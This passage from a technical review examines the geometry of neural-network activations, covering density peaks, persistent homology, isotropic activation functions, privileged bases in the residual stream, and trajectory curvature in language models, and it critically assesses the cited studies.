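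Mabrok's other measure is how much the best-fitting plane rotates between neighbouring points. He reports that it stays bounded, but any finite set of measurements is bounded.

### Density peaks in question answering

An earlier study avoided projections altogether. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues looked for peaks in the density of activations. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and recorded the last token of each prompt. If Vᵢ is the volume of the ball that reaches point *i*'s 16th neighbour, the density there is

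density = 16 / (N × Vᵢ)

The method finds the local maxima, or peaks, and then the highest pass between each pair of neighbouring peaks. It merges two peaks unless the pass between them is significantly lower than both.

The researchers compared prompts without examples, prompts with up to five solved examples, and models fine-tuned on such questions. They scored how well the peaks matched the subjects and the answer letters, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

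| Model | Subjects, early layers, five examples | Answer letters, late layers, with examples | Answer letters, late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |

At layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, 75 of the 77 peaks had over 80% of their points from a single subject. Related subjects, such as chemistry and physics, were also close together. Shared wording probably explains part of this. The examples placed before each question came from a set with only five per subject, so questions on the same subject probably shared the same five, in varying order. Without examples, the match between peaks and subjects was below 0.27.

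The peaks in the late layers depended on the model and its training. In the fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, a few large peaks contained over 70% of the questions, and each was dominated by one answer letter. Llama-3-70B showed a similar pattern without fine-tuning, as long as the prompt included examples. But with five examples and no fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B had 60–70 peaks in the first half of the network and 10–20 in the second. In its last layers, one peak contained 70% of the questions. Doimo and colleagues suggest that when a model is less certain, more activations stay near the boundaries between answers, which flattens the peaks.

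A peak isn't necessarily a separate piece, though, because two peaks can have no empty space between them. With 16 neighbours, the sampling error of each log density is about 0.25, so the default test separates two peaks once the density at the pass between them is roughly 1.8 times lower. In 15 dimensions, this happens when the 16th neighbour is only about 4% further away at the pass than at the peak. Doimo and colleagues caution that density estimates become unreliable above 15 to 20 dimensions, and their activations had between 4 and 22.

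### Counting pieces and holes

Persistent homology counts connected pieces and holes at every distance threshold ε, so one doesn't have to choose a single value. At each ε, it links all pairs of points closer than ε and fills in a triangle whenever its three corners are all linked to each other. As ε grows, pieces merge, and holes appear and then close. The method records the ε at which each piece or hole appears (its "birth") and the ε at which it merges or closes (its "death"). Features that last over a wide range of ε are more likely to reflect the shape of the data than chance.

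The ring of 365 dates with radius 1 becomes one piece with a loop when the linking distance ε reaches 0.017. The loop lasts until ε is about 1.73, when links are long enough for a triangle to cover the centre. If each month's dates instead formed a tight clump, there would be twelve pieces until ε reached about 0.52. The range of ε over which pieces stay separate therefore measures the gaps between them.

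The counts are called Betti numbers. A hollow sphere has the numbers 1, 0 and 1, for one piece, no loops and one cavity. The surface of a doughnut has 1, 2 and 1, for one piece, two loops (one around the central hole and one around the tube) and one cavity.

Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, found that such records are reproducible. They trained 100 image networks from different random starting points and used the births and deaths to calculate distances between layers. The distances between layers within one network correlated, on average, at 0.91 with the corresponding distances from its layers to those of the other networks.

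### Classifiers that gather each class into one piece

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tracked Betti numbers through small networks that learned to separate two entangled classes, such as interlocking rings or nested spheres. They trained each network until it made no errors on its training data. To make layers comparable, they measured distance along a nearest-neighbour graph, as Isomap does, but counted every link as 1.

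By the end of the network, each class had nearly always become a single piece without holes, and most of the change came in the later layers. In one example, where a network had to recognise five discs inside a square, the discs formed 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 pieces in layers 2 to 8.

Whether this supports the continuity hypothesis depends on which points one counts. Gaps within each class disappear with depth, but a gap opens between the classes. The discs and their surroundings together fill the square, so the whole dataset is a single piece at the input, while at the output the two classes are at opposite ends. The network can separate them without tearing the square, by stretching the narrow strip between them.

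Most text doesn't fit this setting, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens and often can't predict the next one with certainty. The closest match is a model fine-tuned to answer with one of four letters, and Doimo and colleagues found clear clusters in the late layers of such models.

### Loops in language models

In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) applied a variant of persistent homology to 32-layer Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia models. At every layer, they linked each prompt's last-token activation to its four nearest neighbours instead of varying the link length. They then followed each hole from layer to layer for as long as enough of its links remained.

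Loops that formed in the early layers tended to vanish quickly, and those that formed in the middle layers lasted longest. In the last two or three layers, many new loops appeared and old ones disappeared. Removing these last layers reduced accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning, while removing layers between the middle and the end had much less effect.

A graph in which each of N points links to four others can have about 3N independent loops before any triangles are filled in, just because it is a mesh, so most of these loops aren't large rings like a calendar. Gardinazzi and colleagues also chose four neighbours because that setting gave the most holes. Their results are better read as a measure of how fast neighbours change between layers. Rapid change near the output fits the idea that the model regroups text by its next token, but neighbours can change completely without gaps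 opening between groups of text.

In *Hidden Holes*, Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024) treated the tokens of a single sentence as a point cloud and found very few holes. Their score adds 0.69 points for each loop and more for each higher-dimensional hole. After early training, all six layers of Pythia-70M scored below 2, which allows for at most two loops. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored in the mid-teens. However, a sentence has few tokens, so we can infer little from this about the shape formed by thousands of texts.

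More recent papers use the method for other purposes. *TIPS* (2026) counts the pieces and loops formed by the tokens of a question at different layers. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows the representations of 250 prompts at five layers during training, and repeats each calculation on 64 overlapping subsets of 160 prompts each.

### Does UMAP create the clusters?

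Robinson and colleagues note that UMAP's creators advise that it may not be the best choice when global structure matters most. The white space between clusters on Mabrok's maps is therefore not a reliable measure of the gaps in the activations. But exaggerated gaps alone don't easily explain why the clusters became distinct only in the final layer. The relationships between neighbouring activations probably changed there, even if the gaps are much narrower than they look.

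The density results show that clusters can appear in late layers even without a projection, at least when a confident model chooses among four letters. But Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B had almost no grouping by answer without fine-tuning, so such clusters aren't inevitable. The evidence for real gaps is weaker for ordinary text. Many of Mabrok's activations lie near the boundaries between tokens, and the homology results for language models describe loops and changing neighbours, not the distances between pieces.

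Osman and colleagues found that groups of passages ending in the same noun merge in the late layers, which is also compatible with clustering by next token. "Paris" and "London" may move together when the same word is likely to follow both, and two uses of "Paris" may move apart when different words are likely to follow them.

Persistent homology could test whether the choice of the next token creates the clusters in the activations that Mabrok mapped. One would measure the distance at which clusters merge, relative to the width of the whole cloud, separately for predictable and unpredictable text. If the hypothesis is right, the gaps should be wide where the next word is nearly certain and narrow or absent where several words are plausible.

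## Activation functions that push small networks towards continuous or clustered representations

Clusters in the late layers of a language model could come from its task of choosing the next token or from how the network is built. George Bird tested the second possibility in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* by training small image networks that differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. With standard functions, the representations bunched into narrow beams, which tended to sharpen in later layers. With functions that treat all directions alike, the representations spread out and tended to become more continuous in later layers. Architecture would then decide whether representations become more clustered or more continuous with depth. But the evidence is mostly visual, and there are good reasons to doubt that it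 carries over to the residual stream of a transformer.

### One vector and two activation functions

A standard activation function works on each neuron separately. The function tanh, for example, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and a layer applies it to every coordinate:

f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …, tanh xₙ)

This function is anisotropic, which means that its effect depends on a vector's direction relative to the neurons' axes. The isotropic version, which Bird proposed in *Isotropic Deep Learning* (2025), applies tanh to the vector's length and keeps its direction:

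f(x) = tanh(|x|) × x / |x|

Both functions turn (5, 0), which lies on an axis, into (1.00, 0). The vector (3, 4) is also 5 long, but here the results differ:

standard: (tanh 3, tanh 4) = (0.995, 0.999)

isotropic: tanh 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.600, 0.800)

The standard function turns the vector from 53 degrees above the first axis to 45 degrees, while the isotropic one only shortens it.

Rotating a vector before applying the isotropic function gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. For tanh applied to each neuron separately, this holds only for transformations that reorder the neurons or flip their signs, according to *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (2024).

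No nonlinear function that works neuron by neuron can be isotropic. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves this for the rules that update a network's weights, and the same argument covers activation functions. Suppose a function φ acts on each coordinate and commutes with every rotation. Rotation leaves the zero vector unchanged, so φ(0) = 0. Rotating (t, 0) by an angle θ gives (t cos θ, t sin θ), so

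φ(t cos θ) = φ(t) cos θ

Shrinking the input by any factor therefore shrinks the output by the same factor, which makes φ a straight line through the origin.

### The networks and the projection

Bird trained autoencoders to reconstruct images. Most of the experiments used CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, and some used handwritten digits. The networks had mostly 18, 24 or 32 neurons per layer and up to three hidden blocks:

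layer 0 = W₀ × image + b₀

layer k = Wₖ × f(layer k − 1) + bₖ

A last activation function and weight matrix turned the final layer back into an image. Training ran for 125 passes through the data, with five networks for each activation function.

This design removes two other possible causes of clusters. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2026) reports that learning to give discrete answers, such as class labels, affects a network's geometry. An autoencoder has no labels to predict. Bird also used gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike, so the training method didn't favour the neurons' axes.

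To visualize the representations, Bird took the plane spanned by two neurons' axes and kept every vector with more than 75% of its length in that plane. Bird repeated this for each pair of neurons, which gives 153 planes for 18 neurons, and overlaid the results in one density plot.

Such a plot can show that vectors gather at particular angles to the axes, but not whether a cloud is connected. If the vectors form one clump in each plane, at an angle that differs between planes, the overlay can look like a smooth ring. The method also misses clusters that point between many axes. A vector with 18 coordinates of equal size has at most a third of its length in any one plane, so it never appears in the plot.

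Vectors near an axis, by contrast, appear in all 17 planes that contain the axis, which exaggerates small irregularities. When Bird applied the method to random vectors with no preferred direction, faint bands still appeared along the axes. Images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1 can also produce false diagonal clusters, so many of the experiments rescaled each pixel to mean zero and standard deviation one.

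### Beams along the axes

The beams in the standard networks were much stronger than these artefacts and narrowed during training. They appeared even at layer 0, before any activation function had acted on the data. Bird repeated the comparison with leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. The isotropic version multiplies vectors shorter than 1 by 0.01 and shortens longer ones by a fixed amount.

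| Activation function | Changes it commutes with | Typical pattern at layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tanh | Reordering neurons, flipping signs | Beams along the axes, sometimes along diagonals |
| Standard leaky ReLU | Reordering neurons | Two opposite beams along one diagonal |
| Leaky ReLU altered to treat both signs alike | Reordering neurons, flipping signs | Mostly beams along the axes, faint in some networks |
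| Isotropic tanh and leaky ReLU | Any rotation or reflection | A broad spread, sometimes with clumps away from the axes |

The altered leaky ReLU is the most informative case because its pattern often resembled that of tanh, which has the same symmetries but a very different curve. In Bird's earlier study, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), when the activation function used other axes, the representations lined up with those instead. Together, these results are good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment. They are weaker evidence of gaps between the axes, because vectors can concentrate near the axes while others still lie between them.

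Bird supports the pictures with one rough count. In standard tanh networks with 18 neurons, about 200,000 points passed the 75% threshold late in training, compared with about 2,000 in the isotropic networks. Bird concludes that a great majority of the representations in the standard networks had joined the beams. That doesn't follow, because one vector can pass the threshold in up to 17 planes, so about 12,000 of the 60,000 images that Bird counts in the training set could produce all 200,000 points.

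The isotropic count is surprisingly low. If directions were spread evenly in 18 dimensions, each plane would catch a share of

(1 − 0.75²)⁸ ≈ 0.13%

of the vectors, or about 12,000 points over all planes. A count of 2,000 suggests that the isotropic networks also favoured some directions, which happened to lie away from the planes. Their representations may therefore be less uniform than the smooth plots imply. Bird also found that the isotropic plots became sparser in wider layers and took this as a sign that the representations fill the available space. But an even spread would thin out about a hundredfold between 18 and 32 neurons, and clumps in arbitrary directions would usually disappear from the plots too.

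### The trend with depth

Bird compared plots of successive layers in the same networks, which had 18 neurons per layer and three hidden blocks. In the isotropic tanh networks, layer 0 had a broad distribution with some clumps, layer 1 was slightly more diffuse, and layer 3 was more even still. In the standard tanh networks, two of the five had visible beams at layer 0, and all five had them at layer 1. The networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same contrast.

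There were several exceptions. In the standard networks, the beams were more diffuse at layer 3 than at layer 2. Some layers of the standard leaky ReLU networks were also more diffuse than layer 0. Isotropic networks with more layers sometimes formed distinct clusters early on, away from the axes, before returning to a smoother distribution. Very narrow standard networks, with 12 neurons, sometimes had unusually few representations near the axes.

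The trend in the standard networks is hard to interpret because three of the five plots at layer 0 were almost blank. Bird suggests that these networks already had clusters, but between the axes, where the method can't detect them. If so, the clusters may have turned towards the axes by layer 1 without becoming sharper. The isotropic trend doesn't have this problem, but it depends on judging by eye how smooth a plot looks. Bird also set the colour scale separately for each network's row of plots, so brightness can't be compared between layers' figures.

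Bird doesn't measure continuity numerically and leaves statistical tests to future work, but does compare reconstruction errors. On rescaled CIFAR images, the isotropic tanh networks had lower errors than the standard ones in every configuration. Without rescaling, the results were mixed, and in one configuration with 32 neurons a standard network did best. Better reconstruction is compatible with a more continuous representation, but reconstruction error doesn't measure gaps in the representation. Counting the connected components of a neighbourhood graph at each layer would test continuity more directly, and would take little compute because the networks are small.

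### How the function could shape the layers

At layer 0, the activation function can influence the representations only through training. Bird works out how one step of gradient descent on a single image moves a layer's vector z:

change in z = −η (|x|² + 1) J g

Here x is the input to the layer, η is the step size, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation function's output. J is the matrix of the function's slopes at z. For standard tanh, J multiplies each coordinate by its own slope, 1 − tanh²(zᵢ). At z = (3, 4) these slopes are 0.0099 and 0.0013, so if both coordinates of g are equal, the first coordinate of z moves about seven times as far as the second. For isotropic tanh, the scaling depends only on the length of z and on whether g points along z or across it, not on the axes. This difference explains how training can favour some angles over others, but not why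 the vectors gather in narrow beams.

From layer 1 onwards, the activation function also acts directly on the representations. Standard tanh reduces the angle between the vectors (3, 4) and (2, 6) from 18 degrees to about 1 degree, while isotropic tanh leaves it unchanged. Squeezing angles this way at each layer could sharpen clusters with depth, particularly since the representations grew longer during training and tanh distorts long vectors most. But squeezing can't be the whole explanation, because leaky ReLU never flattens out and still produced beams. Bird doesn't separate the direct effect from the effect of training.

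### What carries over to transformers

The activation functions in a standard transformer's MLPs act on each neuron separately, but only after a weight matrix has mixed the coordinates of the residual stream. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that in Llama models one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate, whereas its method only reorders the neurons inside an MLP. The rotation symmetry isn't quite exact in practice. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out that many transformers also rescale each coordinate by a learned amount, which doesn't commute with a general rotation.

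The closest counterpart to Bird's layers is therefore an MLP's hidden vector just before the activation function. Beams along the axes would be plausible there, but the activation function gives no particular reason to expect them in the residual stream.

Trained transformers nevertheless have preferred axes in the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are far larger than the rest. The kurtosis should be about 3 if the axes had no special role, but it was far higher. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its performance, so the finished model didn't depend on those axes. When they trained new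 models with a random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, performance stayed the same and the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

They suspected Adam, the training method behind many language models, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve. With gradient descent and momentum, it stayed close to that of a bell curve, although training took about 16 times as many steps. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) almost eliminated the extreme values by having Adam work in rotated coordinates.

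The gradient descent result doesn't fit well with a simple extension of Bird's theory. If that model used an ordinary neuron-by-neuron activation function, as transformers normally do, the function wasn't enough to align the residual stream with its axes. Clusters could still have formed in other directions, which kurtosis can easily miss. The extreme values seen with Adam aren't evidence of clusters, because they don't affect the distances between texts if they are the same for every text.

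Architecture alone also doesn't determine the direction of the trend. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compared tanh with ordinary ReLU in networks with one hidden layer. Both functions act on each neuron separately, but the tanh networks tended to reflect the structure of the target outputs, while the ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the inputs. The data matter as well. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* derives conditions on the data that determine whether each neuron in a simple autoencoder represents a single variable.

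The clusters that Doimo and colleagues found in the late layers of Llama-3-8B are an even clearer counterexample, because they appeared only after fine-tuning, which left the architecture unchanged.

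## Paths through a language model that straighten with depth

The activations in a language model form two kinds of path. A sentence path connects the activations of successive words, such as those in "the quick brown fox", at one layer. A depth path connects the activations of a single word, such as "fox", at successive layers.

Trained language models straighten the paths that sentences trace from token to token, but only up to about the middle layers, and even there the paths turn more sharply than a random walk. The evidence that paths from layer to layer straighten is weaker, partly because each layer adds its output to a running sum.

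### Measuring how much a path bends

The same measure works for both kinds of path. If xₖ is the k-th point, the k-th step is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the angle between successive steps is

angle = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (|vₖ| |vₖ₊₁|) )

The curvature of the path is the average of these angles. For example, a path through (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2) has the steps (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). It turns by 45 and then 90 degrees, so its curvature is 67.5 degrees. Doubling all the coordinates leaves the angles unchanged, so the growth of activations with depth doesn't affect the comparison between layers.

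The angle between successive steps is 0 degrees on a straight path and 180 degrees on a path that keeps reversing. It is about 90 degrees on a random walk in many dimensions, because random directions are nearly perpendicular. It is about 120 degrees on a path through unrelated points, because successive steps share their middle point and the second step partly undoes the first. For independent points centred on zero with an average squared length of S, the inner product of successive steps averages −S and each step has an average squared length of 2S, so the cosine of the angle is about −½.

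### Sentence paths in GPT-2

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, measured the curvature of 8,408 sentences in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Curvature started near 120 degrees, the value for unrelated points, and fell by roughly 10 degrees by the middle of the network. In later layers it stayed level for some sentences and rose for others, so the average increased. They suggest that this is because the late layers have to turn their representations back into words.

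An untrained GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change with depth. Pythia-1.4B, OPT-1.3B and the recurrent network RWKV also straightened sentences only after training, so architecture alone doesn't explain the effect.

The drop was larger in larger models. It also grew as training data increased from 1 million to 100 million words, then levelled off. Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that straighter paths make larger models better at prediction. But size and data improve many things at once, so this is weak evidence that straighter paths cause better prediction.

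They also gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven. From about layer 7, the model's continuations followed straighter paths than the human ones. This may only reflect how predictable the text was, because models tend to produce more predictable text than people do, and sentences with more predictable words had straighter paths in the middle layers.

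### What a drop of ten degrees means

The theory behind these experiments is that a straight path makes the next activation easy to predict by repeating the last step (linear extrapolation). At 110 degrees, this is less accurate than predicting no change. With steps of equal length, it misses the next point by 1.64 step lengths instead of 1. But the angle averages over all 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, so a model could still extrapolate along a few directions in which the path is much straighter.

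Another possible cause, which Hosseini and Fedorenko mention, is that predicting text requires keeping track of context, which changes slowly. A simple calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose each activation is the sum of a context part, which takes a step in a random direction at every token, and an unrelated part specific to that token. If the context's steps are as long as the token-specific part, the cosine between successive steps is −⅓ and the curvature is 109.5 degrees. This matches the curvature of GPT-2 XL's middle layers, even though nothing in the path keeps its direction. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) supports this reading, since it found that direction hardly persisted from one word to the next at what it calls the predictive layer.

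### Curvature beside entropy and task performance

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared curvature with other properties of each layer, including an entropy much like the one Schulte and Rügamer used, but calculated from the tokens of a single prompt. This entropy is low when the tokens' activations lie mostly along a few directions. In Pythia-410M, it dipped in the middle layers. The dip is compatible with the peak in intrinsic dimension at similar depths, because intrinsic dimension is measured across many texts rather than within one prompt. During training, curvature also fell most in the middle of the network, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing.

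The entropy is sensitive to a single unusual token. A hundred perpendicular activations of equal length have an entropy of 4.6, but if one of them becomes 100 times as long, the entropy falls to 0.1. Curvature is less sensitive, because one long activation affects at most three of the angles.

Skean and colleagues also used each layer's activations for 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. Curvature was strongly associated with performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. However, any two quantities that change direction near the middle of a network will look related.

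The training objective may explain why the middle layers stand out. Among five image transformers, only the one trained to predict the next patch of an image had an entropy dip and its best performance in the middle layers. The other four kept improving up to the last layers. Predicting the next item may not be necessary for straightening, though. Hosseini and Fedorenko found that curvature also fell in BERT-large, which is trained to fill in missing words, but in its later layers.

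### Changing the curvature directly

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) tested whether curvature affects a model's predictions. In GPT-2 XL, curvature was lowest around layer 23. Near that layer, curvature over the last few tokens also best predicted how uncertain the model was about the next token. The correlation was only about 0.15, so curvature accounted for about 2% of the variation in uncertainty.

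They then shifted single activations by a fifth of a step and measured how curvature and uncertainty changed. The two rose and fell together only when the shift was along directions in which the sentence's path was already moving. Shifts in random directions, or along the main directions of variation across many texts, had no reliable effect. This is good evidence that the path's own directions matter for prediction, but weaker evidence that curvature itself does, because a shift along the path also changes how similar the activation is to those of earlier tokens.

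In a third experiment, they trained 12-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8. The penalty made the models slightly less uncertain than ordinary ones, but their prediction error was similar. The comparison included only sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction.

Longer context can straighten paths too. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B random walks on a 6 by 6 grid of unrelated words. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model got better at identifying which words were neighbours on the grid, and sentence paths in layers 15 to 25 became straighter.

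Activations that matched the grid's layout would produce this effect without any extrapolation. In the middle of a grid, a random walker is equally likely to go straight, left, right or back, so its average turn is 90 degrees and its next direction can't be extrapolated from its earlier steps. If the activations came to match the layout, their curvature would still fall from about 120 degrees towards 90.

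The effect was inconsistent in tasks with worked examples, such as naming a country's capital. With more examples, paths became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not over the answer itself. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that straightening isn't a general sign of learning from context.

### Paths from layer to layer

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that sentence paths and depth paths both straightened briefly at the last word of a sentence, where the local intrinsic dimension was also highest. But depth paths need different controls from sentence paths, because residual connections make successive layers similar even in an untrained model.

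For example, suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything before it. After *n* additions, the cosine similarity between one layer and the next is

√( n / (n + 1) )

The cosine similarity between consecutive layers is 0.71 after one addition, 0.95 after ten and 0.98 after thirty, even though the path turns by 90 degrees every time. High or rising similarity is therefore not evidence of a straight path.

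*Transformer Dynamics* reported such a rise in Llama 3.1 8B. The study followed the last token of 1,000 passages through 64 points, one before each attention layer and one before each MLP. The steps between points also grew longer, especially in the last third of the network. When a small network compressed the activations to two dimensions, the path curved at first and then straightened. But the compression is nonlinear, so a straight line on the plot may be bent in the original 4,096 dimensions. The study also had no untrained model for comparison.

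For each coordinate, the paper plotted the value against its rate of change across layers and counted full turns of the curve. The average was 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was random. This result is probably an artifact of the method, because any fluctuating quantity circles in such a plot, moving right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. If the rate at each point is the average of the steps before and after it, a pure random walk over 64 points makes about 11 turns. The shuffled control can't reveal this if it reorders the plotted points, because that breaks the link between each value and its rate of change.

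Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) compared trained and untrained networks in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*. They studied GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B with 150 short prompts, usually averaging the activations over each prompt's tokens. In the untrained networks, the similarity between successive layers was above 0.92 throughout. In trained GPT-2, it was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. Residual connections alone can therefore produce high similarity, and in these results training reduced it.

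Pandey and colleagues also measured the angles between steps. The average was 41 to 48 degrees, depending on the model, for prompts that required several steps of reasoning, and 15 to 18 degrees for simple variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat". Paths bent most between about 20% and 45% of the way through the network. In untrained networks, the two types of prompt differed by less than 3 degrees, so the difference seems to come from training. It may not reflect the difficulty of reasoning, though, since the prompts probably also differed in length and vocabulary.

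The angles in the untrained networks would show whether training straightens depth paths overall, but Pandey and colleagues report only the differences between prompt types. Small angles could also come from a drift that all inputs share. If every step is the sum of the same vector of length 3 and an unrelated vector of length 1, the path turns by only about 26 degrees at each step, even if the part that depends on the input is a random walk. Subtracting each layer's average activation before measuring the angles would remove that drift. The results also need replication, because the caption of a figure about words with two meanings refers to "mock data".

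*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) cites earlier work in which a linear map almost perfectly predicted one transformer layer's output from the previous layer's. This linear relationship weakened without residual connections.

### Similar weights in neighbouring layers

The "geometric continuity" in the title of that paper concerns a network's weights, which stay the same for every input after training. For each weight matrix, Jeong and colleagues found the input direction that the matrix amplifies most, v₁. They then compared this direction between neighbouring layers:

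continuity of weights = average of |cos(v₁ at layer l, v₁ at layer l + 1)|

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.82 for the matrices that produce attention queries, while random directions would give about 0.01. It was only 0.13 for the matrices that produce the values attention passes between tokens.

To find the cause, they trained small 16-layer networks on handwritten digits:

| Residual connections | Activation function | Continuity of weights |
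|---|---|---|
| Yes | ReLU | 0.96 |
| Yes | Nonlinear, treats all directions alike | 0.44 |
| Yes | None | 0.26 |
| No | ReLU | 0.36 |

Residual connections give neighbouring layers similar training signals. An activation function aligned with the neurons' axes stops the layers' weights from rotating apart during training.

This is almost the reverse of Bird's result for representations, which tended to become more continuous when the activation function treated all directions alike. The two results don't conflict, because layers with similar weights can still pull a cloud of points apart. For example, suppose every layer has the same weights and replaces a number x with x + tanh(3x). After two layers, four evenly spaced points at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 move to about −2.01, −1.22, 1.22 and 2.01, so the middle gap is about three times as wide as the other two.

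### Straight paths through a broken cloud

Both kinds of path can also be perfectly straight while a gap opens. Suppose two sentences of three tokens each start at these points:

first sentence: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0)

second sentence: (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1)

Neighbouring points are 1 apart, so linking points up to 1.5 apart gives a single connected piece. If every layer moves the first sentence down by 1 and the second up by 1, both sentence paths stay straight at every layer and all six depth paths are straight too, so every angle is zero. After three layers, however, the sentences are 7 apart, and the same rule gives two pieces. The conclusion also holds relative to the width of the cloud, because the gap grows from less than half the cloud's widest distance to almost all of it.
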